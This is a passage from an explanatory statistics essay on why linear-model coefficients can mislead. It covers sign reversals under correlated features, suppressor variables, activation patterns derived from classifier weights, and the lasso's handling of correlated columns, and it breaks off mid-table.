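The warning probably worked because everyone knows that one-bedroom apartments rarely have three bathrooms. If the model had used $P_1$ and $P_2$, participants warned about an unusual combination would have known that something was odd, but not whether to raise or lower the price. The researchers also relied on the plain inputs when they designed the difficult apartments. They could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that designing these apartments would have been harder with a black box.

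These experiments varied the number of features and the visibility of the weights, but not what the features meant. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) didn't vary this either. It asked 1,000 people to run models by hand and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Of the 106 papers in the review by Zytek and colleagues, only one measured the interpretability of features directly with users. It asked 35 people to calculate a feature's value from a formula, which tests arithmetic more than whether they understand what the feature means. A better experiment would give two groups the same apartments, weights and predictions, but rename the columns x1 and x2 for one group. I expect both groups would be about equally good at computing the prediction, but the group with the renamed columns would be much worse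 at noticing when it was absurd.

A formula can confuse readers even when its inputs have plain names. The eight-feature apartment model has a negative weight on the total number of rooms, as if an extra room made an apartment cheaper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that the weight compensates for the correlation between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and suspect that some participants took it for a mistake.

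## Why can a coefficient's sign reverse when a correlated feature is added?

The algebra for two features shows how correlation can produce a negative weight like the one on total rooms in the eight-feature apartment model, even though apartments with more rooms usually cost more.

### The formula for two features

Suppose a model predicts an apartment's price $y$ from its floor area $x_1$ and number of rooms $x_2$, all standardised. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between area and price, $r_2$ the correlation between rooms and price, and $\rho$ the correlation between area and rooms. Because the variables are standardised, a model that uses only one feature gives it a coefficient equal to its correlation with price, so the marginal associations are $r_1$ and $r_2$.

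A model with both features picks $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise the average of $(y - b_1x_1 - b_2x_2)^2$. The average square of a standardised variable is 1, and the average product of two of them is their correlation, so the quantity to minimise is

$$1 + b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2\rho\, b_1 b_2 - 2 r_1 b_1 - 2 r_2 b_2$$

At the minimum the derivatives with respect to $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both zero, which gives

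$$r_1 = b_1 + \rho\, b_2 \qquad\qquad r_2 = b_2 + \rho\, b_1$$

and solving these two equations gives

$$b_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho\, r_2}{1-\rho^2} \qquad\qquad b_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The denominator is positive unless the two features are perfectly correlated, so $b_2$ is negative whenever $r_2$ is less than $\rho\, r_1$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that floor area has a correlation of $r_1 = 0.5$ with the target, rooms have a correlation of $r_2 = 0.3$ with it, and the two features have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ with each other. The standardized coefficients are then $b_1 = 0.26/0.36 \approx 0.72$ for floor area and $b_2 = -0.10/0.36 \approx -0.28$ for rooms. Rooms would have a coefficient of +0.3 if they were the only feature. In the table, $r_1$ and $r_2$ stay the same and only $\rho$ changes.

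| Correlation between area and rooms | Coefficient on area | Coefficient on rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| 0.95 | 2.21 | −1.79 |

The two-feature model still predicts higher prices, on average, for apartments with more rooms. An apartment whose number of rooms is one standard deviation above average has, on average, 0.8 standard deviations more floor area. The model adds $0.8 \times 0.72 = 0.58$ for the area and subtracts 0.28 for the rooms, which comes to +0.30. A reader can't calculate this from the formula alone, because it doesn't contain the correlation $\rho$.

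Correlated features often share the credit without any reversal. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, call this redundancy and say it is the most common situation. With marginal correlations of 0.44 and 0.33 and a correlation of 0.60 between the features, the coefficients are 0.38 and 0.10. If the weaker marginal correlation is 0.10 instead of 0.33, they are 0.59 and −0.26. The condition $r_2 < \rho\, r_1$ also shows how strong a newcomer has to be to reverse a positive sign. Since no correlation exceeds 1, floor area has to be more closely related to price than rooms are, and more closely related to rooms than rooms are to price. (A feature with $r_2 = 0$ meets the condition too, and so gets a negative weight without any marginal association.)

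### What "other features held fixed" means

The coefficient of −0.28 compares two apartments with the same floor area, where one has one standard deviation more rooms than the other. The apartment with more rooms must have smaller rooms on average, and buyers may well pay less for that. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collects 40 ways in which economists get signs they didn't expect, and two of them are of this kind. A model of house prices that includes floor area can give a negative coefficient to having a family room, because at a fixed area the family room takes space from the bedrooms or replaces the dining room. In a model of the auction prices of young racehorses, the mother's prize money had a positive coefficient and her number of wins a negative one, because at equal prize money, a mare with more wins had won races with smaller prizes.

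The same coefficient can be calculated in two steps. The analyst first predicts rooms from area, which gives $0.8x_1$, and keeps the remainder, $x_2 - 0.8x_1$, which is the number of rooms above or below what the area would suggest. The second step is to regress price on this remainder. The remainder's covariance with price is $0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.1$ and its variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the slope is $-0.1/0.36 = -0.28$. *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (2012) gives an example with three air pollutants and the incidence of disease. Carbon monoxide has a coefficient of 857 in a model with nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, and the coefficient is also 857 in a model whose only feature is the part of carbon monoxide that the other two pollutants don't predict. Sulphur dioxide has a coefficient of −279 in the three-pollutant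 model, which is likewise the slope of disease incidence on the amount of sulphur dioxide above or below what the other two pollutants would suggest.

A coefficient in a model with correlated features thus depends only on the part of its feature that the other features don't predict, and that part may vary little. Among apartments of equal area, the standard deviation of the number of rooms is 60% of its overall value at $\rho = 0.8$ and 31% at $\rho = 0.95$. If the features are normally distributed, the share of pairs of equal-area apartments that differ by at least one overall standard deviation of rooms is about 48% with uncorrelated features, 24% at $\rho = 0.8$, and 2% at $\rho = 0.95$. The table's coefficient of −1.79 therefore describes a difference that hardly any pair of similar apartments shows, and the model extrapolates it from much smaller differences.

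Some features can't change unless others do. *Construction and validation of a prediction model for developing type 2 diabetes* used the lasso to pick 14 of 26 features of patients with chronic lung disease. The 14 included both weight and body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared), which had a correlation of 0.865. A patient can't gain weight at a constant BMI without growing taller, so a doctor couldn't use the model's coefficient on weight to advise a patient about dieting. The researchers dropped weight and kept BMI.

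### Stable reversals and reversals by chance

So far the correlations have been exact, but an analyst has to estimate them from a sample. If the sample is too small to separate the effects of two similar features, a coefficient's sign can also reverse.

The variance inflation factor measures this problem. It is the number by which correlation with the other features multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient, for a given sample size and a given amount of unexplained variation in the outcome. With two features it equals

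$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is 2.8 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 10.3 at $\rho = 0.95$. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by factors of 1.7 and 3.2. With more than two features, the share of a feature's variance that all the others predict together takes the place of $\rho^2$.

Suppose that in the whole housing market the true coefficients are 0.4 on area and 0.1 on rooms, and the correlation between the two features is $\rho = 0.95$. In a sample of 100 apartments, the estimated coefficient on rooms has a standard error of about 0.28 and is negative in roughly 36% of such samples. If the features were uncorrelated and the unexplained variation were the same, it would be negative in about 12% of samples. At $\rho = 0.95$, the analyst needs about 2,100 apartments to reduce the chance of a negative estimate to 5%.

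In the earlier example, where the true coefficient on rooms is −0.28, more data makes the negative sign clearer. The estimate is about two standard errors below zero with 100 apartments and about nine with 2,100. A reversal that reflects a stable relation between the features and the outcome becomes clearer as the sample grows, while one caused by sampling error tends to disappear. Analysts can't use the variance inflation factor to distinguish the two, because it depends only on the features, not the outcome. The stable reversal here has a factor of only 2.8, well below the 5 or 10 at which many analysts start to worry.

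Kennedy gives an example of a sign that reverses by chance. The prices of coffee and tea move together over time, so a model of coffee demand that includes both may give the coffee price a positive coefficient, as if people bought more coffee when it got more expensive. He suggests replacing the two prices with their ratio, which removes most of the problem but is a little harder to understand.

Analysts who try many features will run into chance reversals more often. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, imagine a food company that wants its product to look healthy. In their simulation, the product and fat intake both truly raise a measure of heart risk, and the analyst adds columns of random noise until the product's coefficient turns negative while the one on fat stays positive. In one version, with 30 people and weak true effects,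 about one noise column in 130 produced this result. The search through 100 million columns succeeded in 98% of the samples that initially showed the right signs. However, almost none of the reversed coefficients were statistically significant, and reversals became rarer with larger samples. A reader who checks standard errors will therefore catch most of these reversals, though Hu and Yang prove that a large enough search will find a column that produces a significant reversed coefficient.

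### Body weight and body fat in 252 men

A well-known teaching dataset contains a stable sign reversal. Johnson (1996), in *Fitting Percentage of Body Fat to Simple Body Measurements*, published the age, weight, height and ten body circumferences of 252 men, along with their body fat estimated by underwater weighing. Hu and Yang report that body fat has a correlation of 0.62 with weight and 0.82 with abdomen circumference, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.87 with each other.

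Weight has a correlation of 0.62 with the outcome, but its coefficient becomes negative when abdomen is added to the model. This happens because the correlation between weight and abdomen (0.87) times the correlation between abdomen and the outcome (0.82) is 0.71, which is more than 0.62. The standardized coefficients are +1.15 for abdomen and −0.38 for weight. The variance inflation factor is 4.1, but with 252 men the standard error of the weight coefficient is only about 0.07, so chance is a poor explanation for the negative sign.

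The comparison here also describes real people, since men with the same abdomen measurement still differ in weight about half as much as men in general do. Much of that difference comes from height, which has a correlation of about 0.7 with the part of weight that the abdomen measurement doesn't predict (again calculated from Hu and Yang's figures). So the heavier of two men with the same abdomen measurement is usually taller, and fat makes up a smaller share of his body. The negative sign makes sense once the reader knows that the comparison is between men with the same abdomen measurement.

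### Removing features can reverse the signs that remain

Removing a correlated feature can also reverse a sign. If an analyst shortens a model that uses weight and abdomen by deleting abdomen, the coefficient on weight goes from −0.38 to +0.62. Hu and Yang point out that the same geometric condition applies to both adding and omitting a feature. Each deletion changes the comparison that the remaining coefficients describe, even though sparsity is usually meant to make a model easier to read.

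The lasso can do this without anyone choosing to delete a particular feature. Take an invented version of the apartment model in which bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms are all standardised. Bedrooms and bathrooms are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with total rooms. The true relation, apart from noise, is

$$y = 1.0 \times \text{bedrooms} + 1.0 \times \text{bathrooms} - 0.2 \times \text{total rooms}$$

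The covariance of price with bedrooms, and with bathrooms, is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.88$, while its covariance with total rooms is $0.6 + 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.0$. Total rooms is therefore the best single predictor, even though its coefficient in the full model is the smallest and the only negative one. For a penalty $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 1, the lasso keeps only total rooms and gives it a positive weight. As the penalty falls below 0.7, bedrooms and bathrooms enter the model and the weight on total rooms shrinks to zero, then turns negative when the penalty is close to zero. Two analysts using different penalties on the same data could report opposite signs for total rooms.

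Edward Leamer found in 1975 that dropping a feature can't reverse the sign of a coefficient with a larger t-statistic (the estimate's absolute value divided by its standard error) than the dropped feature had. The two-feature equations show why in a simple case. Since $r_2 = b_2 + \rho\, b_1$, dropping $x_1$ can change the sign of $b_2$ only if $b_1$ is larger in absolute value. So if an analyst repeatedly removes the feature with the smallest t-statistic and refits, no remaining coefficient changes sign from one step to the next. This guarantee doesn't apply to the lasso, or when an analyst drops a strong feature because it is expensive to collect or hard to explain.

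A coefficient's size and apparent importance can change greatly even when its sign stays the same. In *Assessing Variable Importance for Best Subset Selection*, Seedorff and Cavanaugh (2024) fitted body-fat data with all 13 features, then used several criteria to select smaller sets. The criterion with the largest penalty per feature gave the sparsest model, which included weight, while two more lenient criteria left it out. The coefficient on weight was more than ten times as large in the sparsest model as in the full model, and its p-value fell from 0.895 to 0.00013. Seedorff and Cavanaugh suspect that weight stands in for the other body measurements when most of them are missing. Someone who saw only the sparsest model would therefore think weight was one of the strongest signs of body fat, though they would have ignored it in the full model.

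Hu and Yang describe a larger example of sign reversal from research on economic growth. The study compared 67 possible explanations of why some countries grow faster, using nearly 89 million regressions. Half of the top 18 features changed sign in more than 2% of the draws.

### Is the reversed sign correct?

Defenders of linear models can argue that a reversed sign is not a defect, because a coefficient compares cases that match on the other listed features, and its sign is correct for that comparison. Kennedy takes this view of the racehorse and family room examples, which he lists as errors of interpretation. Statisticians who study inference after feature selection build this idea into their definitions. In *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, each selected set of features has its own true coefficients, and a confidence interval is correct if it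 contains the true value for that set. The coefficient on weight can then be positive in one model and negative in another without an error in either.

The body-fat example supports this reply because the sample is large enough, matching men exist, and the comparison has a sensible physical explanation. The reply is weaker for the apartments with $\rho = 0.95$. In a sample of 100, the estimated sign is often wrong even for a comparison that holds the other feature fixed, and when the sign is right, it describes a difference between pairs of apartments that hardly exist.

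The reply also assumes that the relationships in the data are roughly linear. UCLA OARC's help page *why dont my regression coefficients make sense* simulates an outcome that has a linear relation with one feature and a curved relation with another, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two features. One coefficient changes sign when the other feature is added, which the page describes as a possible sign that the model has the wrong form. A reader could then mistake an artefact of the wrong form for a real difference between matched cases.

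The reply is hardest to defend when the regression correctly estimates one quantity but the reader wants to know another. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, discuss the hypothesis that poor growth in the womb causes disease in later life. Many studies found that lower birth weight went with higher blood pressure only after they adjusted for adult body size. Tu and colleagues simulated 1,000 men with realistic correlations: 0.11 between birth weight and blood pressure, 0.50 between adult weight and blood pressure, and 0.52 between the two weights. The formula gives birth weight a coefficient of −0.21, although heavier babies in these data tend to have slightly higher blood pressure as adults.

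The negative coefficient comes from comparing men of the same adult weight. Of two such men, the one who was lighter at birth has gained more since, so the coefficient reflects growth after birth as much as growth before it. A reader can't tell from the sign alone whether small babies are at risk. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, argues that choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted figures depends on what causes what, and that statistical criteria can't settle the choice.

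To interpret a coefficient, a reader has to know what the model holds fixed. This is easy when the other feature is a waist measurement, but an opaque feature makes even the coefficients of plainly named features hard to interpret. Suppose a lender's formula is $z = -1 - 0.4\,m + 1.2\,S$, where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $S$ is a risk score from another company. The score presumably rises with missed payments, so the negative weight on $m$ might be a correction for a score that penalizes them too heavily, or it might be sampling error. Although the meaning of "missed payments" is clear, its coefficient compares borrowers who have the same $S$, and nobody who lacks the formula for $S$ can say in what respects those borrowers are alike.

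## How can a feature unrelated to the outcome earn a large weight?

A feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome can still earn a large weight if it is correlated with another feature in the model. Suppose a model has two standardised features, and the second is uncorrelated with the outcome. The equations for the coefficients then give the second feature a weight of $-\rho$ times the weight of the first, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. If the first feature's weight is nonzero, the second's is zero only when the two features are uncorrelated.

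Such a feature is a suppressor variable. It has no marginal association with the outcome, but it improves the prediction because the model can use it to cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a physiological marker that rises with a disease and has a different normal level in men and women, while the disease itself is equally common in both. With invented numbers, healthy women might average 10 on the marker and healthy men 14, and the disease might add 3 in either sex. The formula

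$$\text{score} = \text{marker} - 4 \times \text{male}$$

gives 10 for the average healthy person and 13 for the average patient. The weight on sex is four times the weight on the marker, and a clinician could easily conclude that being male protects against the disease. Deleting the term would make the formula worse, because the average healthy man, at 14, would look sicker than the average woman with the disease, at 13.

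The idea of suppression is much older than machine learning. Wilming and colleagues cite a 1941 survey by Paul Horst and others on predicting how people will fare in jobs, school and marriage. Conger proposed a revised definition of suppressor variables in 1974, and Friedman and Wall published graphical views of suppression and multicollinearity in 2005. Some writers use the term more broadly. Nickerson and Brown, for example, include Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are split into groups. Here, a suppressor is a feature that has no marginal association with the outcome.

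### Two channels and one signal

The problem matters in brain research, where researchers often train a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states from many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes, and then map the weights to show where in the brain the difference lies. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

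Their first example has two channels:

$$x_1 = s + d \qquad\qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is a distractor such as the heartbeat. The best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. If $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, the channels measure 6 and 5, and the difference is 1. The weights, $(1, -1)$, are equally large, but only the first channel contains the signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, a reader can infer from the two nonzero weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal. The same problem can arise when the channels are time intervals instead of places on the head. A classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus may put a large weight on the activity before, although that activity can't be a response to the stimulus.

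In the second example, the channel without the signal gets the larger weight. The two mental states have average readings of $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so the second channel is the same on average in both. The noise is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix in each state:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

For data like these, the most accurate classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the two averages:

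$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.90 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight of 2 comes entirely from the noise. Within each state, when $x_2$ is one unit higher, $x_1$ is on average $0.30/0.15 = 2$ units lower, so adding $2x_2$ cancels the part of the noise in $x_1$ that $x_2$ predicts. The variance of the noise falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the gap between the two states stays at 3. The correlation with the class (the mental state, coded as +1 or −1) rises from 0.83 for $x_1$ alone to 0.92 for $x_1 + 2x_2$, and the classifier's error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%.

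The factor of two depends on the units. If the analyst standardises both channels first, the weight on $x_2$ is only 0.43 times the weight on $x_1$. A suppressor can never outweigh the informative feature when there are only two standardised features, since the ratio of the weights is $-\rho$, but it can when there are more. Suppose ten channels each record $s + d$ plus some noise of their own, and an eleventh records $d$ alone. The best model has to subtract $d$ once for each of the ten, so the eleventh channel gets a weight ten times as large as any other. If all the components have the same variance, its weight is still about 5.8 times as large after standardising, so ranking channels by standardised weight would put the only one without any signal at the top.

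### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing backward models from forward models. A backward model calculates the signal from the channels, as a classifier does. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in each channel. The weights of a backward model have to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and a reader can't tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose. The coefficients of a forward model only describe where the signal appears and how strongly.

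Any linear backward model can be converted into a forward model. Let $x$ be the vector of features, each with its average subtracted, and let $\hat{s} = W^\top x$ be the output, where $W$ contains the weights. The forward model has the form

$$x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. To find $A$, multiply both sides by $\hat{s}^\top$ and average over the data. The left side becomes the average of $x x^\top W$, which is $\Sigma_x W$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The right side becomes $A\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, and the term with $\varepsilon$ vanishes. Therefore

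$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Haufe and colleagues call the columns of $A$ activation patterns. For a formula with one output, each entry of the pattern is the slope from regressing a feature on the output, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the output.

In the second example, $\Sigma_x$ has to include the difference between the two states, which adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of the first channel:

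$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the activation pattern is $(1, 0)$.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| Weight after standardising, relative to channel 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with the class | 0.83 | 0 |
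| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

As with the apartments, the formula alone is not enough, because the conversion also requires the covariances. The formula $x_1 + 2x_2$ would also be the best classifier for a different dataset, in which the noise in the two channels is independent and equally strong and the class averages are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. In that dataset, the second channel is more informative, and the activation pattern is proportional to $(1, 2)$. The number of covariances, counting variances, grows from 3 for two features to 2,080 for 64.

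Haufe and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the conversion. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome, which the analyst could have calculated without fitting a model. The multivariate model therefore improves the prediction but adds nothing to the interpretation. (The proportionality is not exact for models with a penalty or a different measure of error.) Noise left in the model's output also makes noisy channels show up in the pattern. If another brain process tends to occur together with the one under study, the pattern will include that process's channels as well.

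### Sparse weights in a 64-channel simulation

A penalty on the weights can remove features the model doesn't need, so Haufe and colleagues tested whether it would also remove the suppressors. They used artificial data from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% random noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and fitted three logistic models to each: one without a penalty, one with the lasso penalty (L1) and one with the ridge penalty (L2). They chose the strength of each penalty by testing predictions on held-out data.

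They then compared each set of weights with the true pattern of the signal across the 64 channels. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 for the sparse weights from the L1 penalty and 0.76 for the dense weights from the L2 (ridge) penalty. The activation patterns calculated from all three models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern, as did the covariance of each channel with the class.

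All three models put large, mostly negative weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. So unlike sign reversals caused by sampling error, they would not go away with more data.

The first two-channel example shows why the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. If $s$ and $d$ have the same variance and the analyst standardises the channels, the lasso keeps only $x_1$ for penalties between about 0.29 and 0.71, and adds $x_2$ below 0.29. The model can explain all of the variance in $s$ with both channels, but at most half with $x_1$ alone. An analyst who picks the penalty that gives the best predictions will therefore keep the suppressor, $x_2$. A stronger penalty would remove it but make the model much less accurate.

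Sparse weights also don't imply a sparse activation pattern. Suppose ten channels contain the signal, and the first records it perfectly while the other nine add their own noise. The best model uses only the first channel, so its weights are $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, but the activation pattern is $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ because the signal is equally strong in all ten channels. A reader of this one-term formula might think that the signal occurs in only one channel. The first two-channel example shows the reverse, with two nonzero weights but only one nonzero entry in the pattern.

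An analyst who believes that the signal really does appear in only a few channels can put the penalty on the pattern instead. Haufe and colleagues suggest choosing $A$ to minimise

$$\sum_n \big\lVert x(n) - A\hat{s}(n) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

where $n$ runs over the measurements. For a single output this amounts to a separate one-feature lasso for each channel, so the penalty removes channels that have little covariance with the output. A perfect suppressor has none, so it drops out whatever the penalty. In the simulation, these sparse patterns were slightly less accurate than the unpenalised ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the order reversed with fewer measurements. Haufe and colleagues still recommend penalties on the weights when data are scarce, because they help the model recover the signal. Their objection is to treating the surviving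 weights as a map of where the signal is.

### How common are suppressors in real data?

A simulation in which the distractor makes up 60% of the data can show that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. Haufe and colleagues also analysed real recordings from 59 scalp electrodes on one person. They extracted five rhythms in the 8–13 Hz range and, for each one, tested whether a single electrical source inside the head could account for the scalp maps of its activation pattern and its weights. The activation patterns fitted a single source almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but the weights did not (0.27 to 0.56). The largest weights were always over the centre of the head, even for rhythms that came from the back. This is good evidence that weights can mislead in real recordings, although it comes from one person and a method that extracts rhythms without predicting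 an outcome.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, think the danger is often smaller than this suggests. They object that Haufe and colleagues chose specific cases in which the signal was weak compared with the noise. They used recordings from electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient at rest, so the noise and its correlations between channels were real. They divided the recording from the 38 usable channels into trials of two made-up conditions. In one condition, they added an artificial signal to 2 to 38 of the channels, at 1 to 8 times the strength of the noise.

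Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two classifiers on each version of the data: a support vector machine, which uses all the channels, and a sparse method that selects among them. Both sometimes gave weight to channels without any added signal, but only when the signal was weak. Even then, these channels seldom ranked among the top ten, and the sparse method had fewer of them. Tests of one channel at a time also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong, so the researchers doubt that such tests can serve as the ground truth. They conclude that weights are a reasonable guide to the signal in some cases, but concede that it is hard to know whether a given dataset is one of those cases.

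Part of the disagreement may come from how the models were fitted. Without a penalty on large weights, a stronger signal doesn't reduce the suppressor's weight. If the averages in Haufe's second example were ±15 instead of ±1.5, the best weights would still be in the ratio 1 to 2. But the suppressor would raise the correlation with the class only from 0.998 to 0.999, so a penalty would tend to shrink its weight. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used models with such a penalty. Wilming and colleagues used unpenalised logistic regression on 64-pixel images, and found large weights on the distractor's corner even when the classifier was almost perfect. If this explanation is right, suppressors are mainly a problem when the informative features are noisy, which is also when an analyst has the most to gain from combining them.

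Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda point out that they did not vary the correlations between channels. This makes their results less reassuring, because a suppressor's weight depends on those correlations. Recordings from a single patient can't show what would happen if the correlations were stronger.

Nobody in this debate offers a count of how often suppressors occur in practice. Wilming and colleagues say that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, say that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets", but they support this with illustrations rather than counts. In one, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model still needs age because normal blood pressure rises with age.

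Perfect suppressors are probably rare, because few features have exactly zero association with an outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) mention this as a limitation of their analysis in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. But their rarity doesn't make the weights much safer to interpret, because a near-suppressor can have a weight with the opposite sign to its marginal association, as in the body-fat data. If the second channel in Haufe's example averaged −0.1 in the first state and +0.1 in the second, its correlation with the class would be −0.25, but its weight would still be positive and about 1.8 times the weight on the first channel.

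### Does a weight describe the model or the data?

There is another way to defend the weights, which doesn't depend on how common suppressors are. The weight of 2 in $x_1 + 2x_2$ is an accurate description of the formula, because raising $x_2$ by one unit and leaving $x_1$ alone raises the output by two. On this view, readers go wrong when they treat a fact about the model as a fact about the brain. Hugh Chen and co-authors put the choice in the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

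Wilming, Budding and colleagues draw the same distinction, between features that influence the model's output, which for a linear model are those with nonzero weights, and features that are statistically dependent on the outcome. In the marker example, sex belongs to the first set but not the second. They accept that the first set can be useful, for instance in finding faults in a model. If the electrode for $x_2$ in Haufe's second example broke, an engineer would need to know that the classifier depended on it, and the activation pattern of zero would not show this.

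They consider the first set insufficient, however, because correlated features don't vary independently. In the example $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$, editing the number recorded for $x_2$ changes the output of $x_1 - x_2$. But if the patient's heartbeat gets stronger, both channels change by the same amount and the output stays the same. The weight of −1 describes the effect of the edit, which never happens while the electrodes work properly. So whether the classifier "uses" the heartbeat depends on which change the reader has in mind.

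This ambiguity matters when a formula includes a protected attribute such as race or sex. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a nonzero weight on such an attribute. The attribute might predict job performance, or it might correct for a bias in another feature, such as a test on which one group scores lower for reasons unrelated to the work. A regulator would probably judge these cases differently, but the two formulas could be identical. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even the simplest model has no unambiguous interpretation without knowledge of how its data came about. They grant that sparse models give people fewer features to investigate, but say that a nonzero weight in one can still belong to a suppressor.

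They also want a stricter standard for methods that score feature importance. Under their "statistical association property", a method may rate a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the outcome. Linear weights fail this test, and so do many methods for explaining more complex models. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues showed this by deriving the score that each method gives to the suppressor in a two-feature problem. The methods that gave it a nonzero score included LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different decision, also included changes to the suppressor, which would affect the model's score but not the outcome.

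In an experiment with 100 simulated datasets, Wilming, Budding and colleagues compared many explanation methods by how well they separated pixels related to the class from unrelated ones. Activation patterns were among the best, while LIME levelled off at a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the experiment counted a pixel as important only if it had a marginal association with the class, meaning that the pixel was related to the class when considered alone. For a linear model, an activation pattern measures nearly the same thing. The result shows that weights are a poor guide to marginal associations, but not that every reader should want to know those associations. A reader who wants to know which inputs affect the prediction would have scored the methods differently.

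The standard also has a drawback when features matter only in combination. Suppose an outcome is positive when two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign and negative otherwise. Neither signal alone is associated with the outcome, so a strict test would reject both, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition needs more work for such cases.

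*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to non-linear models. In its example, the model has three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. An explanation method such as LIME approximates this curved function with a linear formula near the case being explained. For a case with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, the formula's weights are proportional to $(0.5, 2, 1.5)$, which makes the suppressor look three times as important as $x_1$.

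Their method, PatternLocal, regresses each feature on the output of this local formula, giving more influence to data points near the case. This turns the weights $(0.5, 2, 1.5)$ into a pattern proportional to $(0.5, 2, 0)$. In a simulation with 2,500 data points, the suppressor's score fell almost to zero, while LIME and two other methods gave it substantial importance. The exact zero comes from using the covariances of the whole dataset, though, and giving more influence to nearby points changes those covariances. If the data are normally distributed and the neighbourhood is very narrow, the features are almost uncorrelated within it, and the pattern becomes proportional to the weights. Analysts therefore have to choose a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features vary together but narrow enough for a linear formula to describe the model.

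## Why does the lasso keep one correlated feature and drop the others, and what helps?

Murdoch and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can change which features are selected. In the lasso, this instability comes from how the penalty treats similar columns.

### Two identical features

Suppose a bank has stored the same column twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the best sum is 0.8, every way of dividing it gives the same predictions, but not always the same penalty:

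| Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
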